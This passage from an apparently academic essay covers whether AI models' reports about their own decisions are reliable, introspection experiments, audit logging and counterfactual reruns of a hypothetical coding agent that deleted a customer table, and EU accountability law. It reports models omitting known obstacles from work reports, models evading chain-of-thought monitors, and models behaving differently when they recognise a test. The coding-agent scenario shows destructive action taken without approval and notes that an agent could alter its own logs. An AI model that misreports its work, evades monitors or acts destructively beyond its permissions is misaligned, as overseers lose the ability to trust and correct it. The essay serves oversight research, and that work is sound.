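The original models serve as the outsider. Common sense about what people generally want from a flat barely helped them predict Macbeth's random preferences. The trained models couldn't have inferred their weights from earlier choices, because they made none in the conversations where they reported the weights. So they had some information about their own preferences that common sense doesn't supply. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Practice reduces this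 to about 45%. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, only slightly better than the models' after practice.

The models practiced on correct answers for half of the shoppers and were tested on the other half, so they had learned something more general than a list of weights. The results for existing preferences are harder to interpret, because a model might succeed by guessing well. If it chooses cereal for Jean Valjean using common ideas about the character, it can use the same ideas to guess its own weights. To rule this out, one could ask a different model to guess them.

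Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught them to choose like Macbeth and, as a side effect, to describe his preferences, without the description depending on the process that makes the choices. One could test this by altering the preference inside the network and checking whether the description changes too.

The experiment nevertheless weakens the sceptic's claim that a language model's statements about its decisions are always invented. It also shows how an engineer could check a particular statement. If the coding agent says it cares far more about not breaking other modules than about finishing quickly, the engineer can give it a series of choices between slow, safe fixes and fast, risky ones. The engineer can then estimate from those choices how much weight the agent gives to safety and speed, and compare the estimate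 with what it said.

### Detecting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must affect the report internally, rather than through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before it says so. A model that says "I am thinking about love" merely because something pushed it towards the word "love" would not meet this last condition.

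To create an internal state with known content, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. The prompt explained that researchers could plant thoughts in this way and asked whether the model noticed one. A reply counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word.

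Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When nothing had been planted, the standard versions of the models Lindsey tested gave no false positives in 100 trials. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests did, so their positive reports are weaker evidence.

If Opus 4.1 were given 200 trials, with a concept planted in half of them, it would correctly report about 20 concepts and raise few false alarms, if any, so a detailed yes would be good evidence. If every other reply counted as a no, a concept would have been planted in about 80 of those roughly 180 cases, so a no would be very weak evidence. In one actual trial where the planted concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

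Planting a concept might have made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the model didn't start saying yes. The model might also have claimed to notice a thought because this let it talk about the concept. When a new prompt let it talk about any concept even if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

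The prompt helped a great deal, though. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. The coding agent is therefore unlikely to volunteer that something odd has affected its decision. Lindsey also warns that a model may embellish a correct report. Opus 4.1 might rightly say that it noticed "dust" and add that the thought feels intrusive, but the experiment supports only the first claim. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), accordingly scores noticing a thought separately from identifying it.

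In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when they also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, it tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer seems to have depended on the text and on those earlier activations, which the researchers could falsify. Similarly, people can be led to defend a photograph they didn't choose when a conjuring trick swaps it for the one they did.

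This bears on Keshet's demand that an agent be able to justify or repudiate what it does. The model disowned an output for a reason connected to how that output came about, which is more than a ready-made apology does. But this is a very small part of what Keshet has in mind, because recognizing that one didn't intend a word is different from deciding that an intended action was wrong.

### Obstacles missing from reports of work

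For systems like the coding agent, the most practical evidence comes from tests of how they report on their work. A system can behave better than another and still give a worse account of what it did. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

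Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" suggests that the models had the information and left it out. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer, which would be hard to explain if the models were unable to report the obstacles. The omissions are more like the difference between reasoning and answer that Young found than like the arithmetic case, in which the model had no accurate account to give.

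Suppose the coding agent reports that it has fixed the invoice bug but doesn't mention that the tax tests never ran because a file was missing. It may be trying to look successful, or it may have learned in training that people prefer short, cheerful summaries. In either case, the omission gives us no reason to doubt that it was trying to fix the bug, though in the first case it also had a goal the user didn't give it.

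Tests of this kind can also misjudge how a system reports on real work. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognize a test and change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants. In a recent study, the models most prone to this respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse on this measure than they were. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the comparison between GPT-6.2 and its predecessor is probably informative even if the exact rates don't carry over.

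The system card that Mowshowitz quotes also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This makes its written reasoning less useful for checking its explanations. Evading monitors doesn't make the model less of an agent, in the sense of something that pursues goals, because carrying out a plan while leaving it out of the written reasoning takes at least as much control as stating it.

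## Reconstructing decisions from records

The coding agent's account of the deletion may leave out the real cause, and the company that trained its model may be unable to identify that cause because the network is opaque. The engineer can still reconstruct much of what happened from records. The scaffold can save the model's full input and output at each step, and an investigator can use these records without understanding how the model computed the output.

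### What a usable record contains

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool for auditing AI agents. Before every call to the model, TRACE saves the complete context and the exact request that goes to the company hosting the model. It also saves every tool call and file change, and follows each memory from its selection to its appearance in the context. For the coding agent, a usable record needs at least these entries:

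| Entry | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model has changed since the last good run |
| Prompt, with the full context | What the model had to go on at each step |
| Retrieved text | Whether a document or web page misled it |
| Tool calls and results | What it did and what came back |
| Random seed and temperature | How much the action depended on a random draw |
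| Memory contents | Which notes reached the context, and who wrote them |
| Permissions | What the system could do, and who allowed it |
| Approvals | Who agreed to which action, and what they saw first |

A model's name may not identify its version, because a provider can change the model behind the name. TRACE therefore saves both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports.

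An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned. It proposes measuring separately how many important actions appear in the log and whether enough detail survives to reconstruct them. Suppose the coding agent took 400 such actions. If the log contains 392 of them but has enough detail for only 98, it covers 98% of the actions, and an investigator could reconstruct a quarter of those it covers.

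*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a log for each component, because the fault may not be in the model. For example, the model might write that it should not delete a table and quote the command to avoid, and the parsing code might then run that command. An investigator who had only the list of tool calls would blame the model. Full logs can contain customers' personal data, so the paper suggests that incident reports could use redacted versions.

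*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the model's written reasoning as especially important, because intentions often appear there before the model acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to also record rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. That influence is difficult to record. A scaffold can log that a document was in the context, but the only evidence of how the document influenced a decision is what the model wrote, and the hint experiments showed that the model can leave out a lot.

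The coding agent can edit files, so it could alter a log stored among them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents' runs, warns that a log anyone can edit is not evidence, because an altered log looks just like a genuine one. A common remedy is to store with each entry $e_i$ a short fingerprint $h_i$, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

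Changing one entry then changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Someone with full access could recalculate all those fingerprints, so the operator should regularly send the latest one somewhere that person can't reach. Matching fingerprints show that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but the scaffold may still have left something out.

### What the log shows about the deletion

Suppose the engineer has such a log for the night when the customer records disappeared.

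| Question | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It sent the database a command to delete the table "customers_legacy", which succeeded |
| When? | At 02:14, in step 212, just after a test failed because the disk was full |
| On what input? | The user's instruction, the disk error, and a three-week-old note saying that legacy tables hold test data |
| Under whose authority? | It used an account to which the platform team had given write access. Nobody approved the command, because a settings file listed the database as a test database |
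| Why this option? | The log doesn't settle this |

With the first four answers, the engineer can already fix three problems: the settings file is wrong, the account has more access than it needs, and the note is false. The memory file's history may also show whether an earlier session wrote the note when it was still true or a person added it later.

It is harder to tell why the agent deleted the table when it could have cleared a cache, stopped, or asked the user. At step 212, it reasoned about the full disk but did not mention the note. The log is consistent with the note having made no difference, but also with it being the unstated reason the agent considered the table safe to delete.

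### Replaying a run and changing it

An investigator can replay a run by playing back the recorded outputs or by running the model again. Playing back the outputs always gives the same result and helps find mistakes in the scaffold, but it reveals nothing new about the model. Running the model again might reveal more, though it may not reproduce the original run, even with the same seed.

One reason is the rounding that varies with server load, described earlier. Another is that the provider may have updated the model. The surroundings also change: the table is gone, the disk has space again, and a web page the agent read may have new text. These differences add up over a long run. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the original, independently of the others, all 212 steps would match with a probability of only

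$$0.99^{212} \approx 0.12$$

*NovaFabric* concludes that running an agent again is a new experiment, not a reproduction. But the engineer can learn more from a well-designed experiment than from a perfect copy, which would only delete the table again. The engineer can restore the context from just before step 212, connect the agent to a copy of the database, and let it choose its next action many times, with and without the note. This is a counterfactual rerun, which tests what would have happened if something had been different. It starts from the recorded context, so differences from rerunning earlier steps don't build up.

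Suppose the agent deletes the table in 31 of 50 runs with the note and in 4 of 50 without it. If about 4 of every 50 runs would end in deletion anyway, at least this share of the deletions depended on the note:

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.08}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

Fifty runs of each kind give only a rough estimate, but they are good evidence that the note mattered. As in the earlier tests, the engineer should also try an irrelevant change, such as removing an unrelated note.

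Suppose that freeing the disk also reduces the deletions to 4 in 50. The shares of deletions attributed to the note and to the full disk would then add up to more than 100%, because most of the deletions needed both. Neither would be the single "real" cause, and the engineer could fix whichever is easier, or both.

Reruns also have limits. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the engineer can test only its successor. Even when the result is clear, it shows only what affected the choice, not how the network turned the note into a command.

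### Traceability is not a criterion of agency

A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct from records what led to it. Traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, though the two may seem linked because an action has to lead back to someone who did it. An engineer can trace everything a thermostat does, yet a thermostat is at best a borderline agent. A person is plainly an agent, even though nobody could reconstruct from records why they took a particular route home yesterday.

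The coding agent would choose the same edits if the engineer turned off a log that it never reads, even though those edits might then be harder to reconstruct. If traceability were a criterion for agency, the operator could turn an agent into a non-agent by changing a setting.

We may need records to tell whether a system is an agent, but they are evidence of agency rather than part of it. There is one exception, where the system itself uses the log. If the coding agent reads its log at the start of every session to find out what it was doing, deleting the log would prevent it from continuing a plan from the night before. The log would then matter to its agency because it served as memory, whether or not people could inspect it.

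### The responsibility gap

Traceability matters much more for deciding who is responsible. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. By that principle, if a machine learns rules that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, neither of them is responsible for what it does, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

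The principle requires the wrong kind of control. A dog's owner can decide whether to use a lead without being able to predict every bite. Similarly, nobody had to understand the model to limit the account's access, correct the settings file or keep a backup. The people involved also knew that such systems are unpredictable, which is a reason to blame them more for giving one the power to delete records. The Singapore Consensus divides record-keeping along similar lines. Developers should build the logging, deployers should set it up and protect it, and whoever coordinates a group of agents should keep the records consistent.

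This doesn't close the gap completely. If everyone took reasonable precautions and the agent still failed in a way nobody had seen before, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and Matthias's argument may hold for such harms. But it doesn't follow that the customers should bear the loss. The law could still make a company pay, as it often does for defective products without proof of carelessness.

Records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Suppose a reviewer had approved the deletion at the end of a night with 300 similar requests. The log would show the approval, but not whether the reviewer had been told that the database was live or had had time to check. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective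 oversight. If a company records only the approval, it can easily blame the reviewer for a process that somebody else designed.

### Whether machines should have to explain more than people

People can't produce a log of their thoughts, and experiments on choice blindness showed that they can sincerely defend choices they never made. Some philosophers therefore see a double standard in demanding detailed explanations from machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 paper by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that some proposed regulations hold AI to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

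In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli develops the case using Dennett's intentional stance. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, not see scans of their brains. Zerilli thinks a similar explanation of an automated decision is often enough to assess whether the decision was justified. The explanation should be brief, which usually means describing something like the system's beliefs and goals, and it should let people predict what the system would do with other inputs.

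One of Zerilli's examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it relied on whether there was snow in the picture, since most of its training photos of wolves had snow in them. The explanation "It believes that snow means a wolf" is enough to show that the classification is unjustified, even though it doesn't describe the network's calculations. Similarly, a prisoner who learned that a parole tool treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of danger could challenge the score without seeing the tool's weights.

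Zerilli accepts that knowing a system's reasons is not always enough. Engineers may need more detail to repair a malfunction. A reason can also be clear but hard to evaluate. One system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that knew only that the system "believed" asthma was a good sign might send home the patients who most needed treatment.

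In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using models that people can interpret from the start for high-stakes decisions, because a simplified explanation of an opaque model doesn't perfectly match the model. Zerilli replies that an explanation can be simplified as long as it reliably tracks what the model does.

Rudin's argument is stronger when a simple model would do the job. Zerilli reports that one American risk tool used 137 variables, but its scores could be predicted from an offender's age and number of previous convictions. If so, a court could openly use a rule with those two variables, and nobody would have to argue about whether an explanation matched the tool. Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to the coding agent, because no interpretable model can do comparable work. But the company could let the agent write code and leave deletions to a short script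 that removes only tables on an approved list.

Zerilli also assumes that the systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" in good faith. That was fair for a network that scores prisoners, but it is not a safe assumption for language models, some of which are now better at evading the monitors that read their reasoning. The requirement that an explanation predict behaviour therefore matters more. The engineer can accept "it believed the note" because most of the deletions stopped when the note was removed, not because the agent offered that explanation.

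*Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, defends a double standard, arguing that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. There are at least practical reasons for a double standard. A biased model can affect every prisoner in the country, rather than only one parole officer's cases. We can also easily save every input a model receives, which is impossible with a person. It therefore seems reasonable to require better records for machines than for people, even if Zerilli is right about how detailed an explanation has to be.

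### What EU law requires, and from whom

The EU's AI Act sets duties on records in Article 12 and on explanations in Article 86, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own rules on automated decisions. These rules apply to different parties: the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed; the deployer, which uses it; and the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data.

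| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build high-risk systems so that they can keep logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | Not itself postponed, but depends on rules that are |
| Not subject people to certain fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Controller | Applies |
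| Give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions (GDPR, Article 15) | Controller | Applies |

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, seeds or memory files. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

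These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The July regulation did not postpone the chapter containing this article, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply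 until December 2027. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can demand under it before then. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objected to a European Commission proposal to change that. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October (Council of the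 EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their position, so the existing article still applies.

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the controller claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or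 court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" matter for language models. If a company asked a model to justify a credit score afterwards and sent the customer its reply, the reply might clearly explain a procedure that was not used to produce the score.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. A customer might learn, for example, that they would have passed with two fewer late payments. If the company had saved the original inputs and model, it could work this out by changing the inputs and running the model again. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) warns that such explanations simplify opaque systems and can mislead the public about the values built into them. It proposes explaining a system by the goals its designers gave it. The customer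 probably needs both explanations, because knowing about the late payments helps with the next application but doesn't show whether the score was designed to predict unpaid bills or to find the most profitable customers.

None of these duties falls on the AI system itself. They also wouldn't help the customers whose records the coding agent deleted very much, because software that repairs invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, and deleting a table by mistake is not a decision about the people listed in it. Those customers would have to rely on other law, such as data security rules.

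### What developers disclose about deployed agents

Where the law doesn't require records, a buyer depends on what developers choose to provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, as they stood at the end of 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, covering matters such as memory, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. Public information was missing for 227 of the 1,350 entries overall, but for more than half of those on safety (135 of 240). Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the 30 agents.

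A developer may have a safeguard even if its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents, so they could have missed good logs that a company keeps but hasn't described publicly. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Many companies that sell agents therefore depend on another company for the model, and may be unable to preserve the version that made a particular decision. A business that wants to investigate its coding agent's mistakes should find out before deployment who will save the model version, the full context and the memory file, and for how long.
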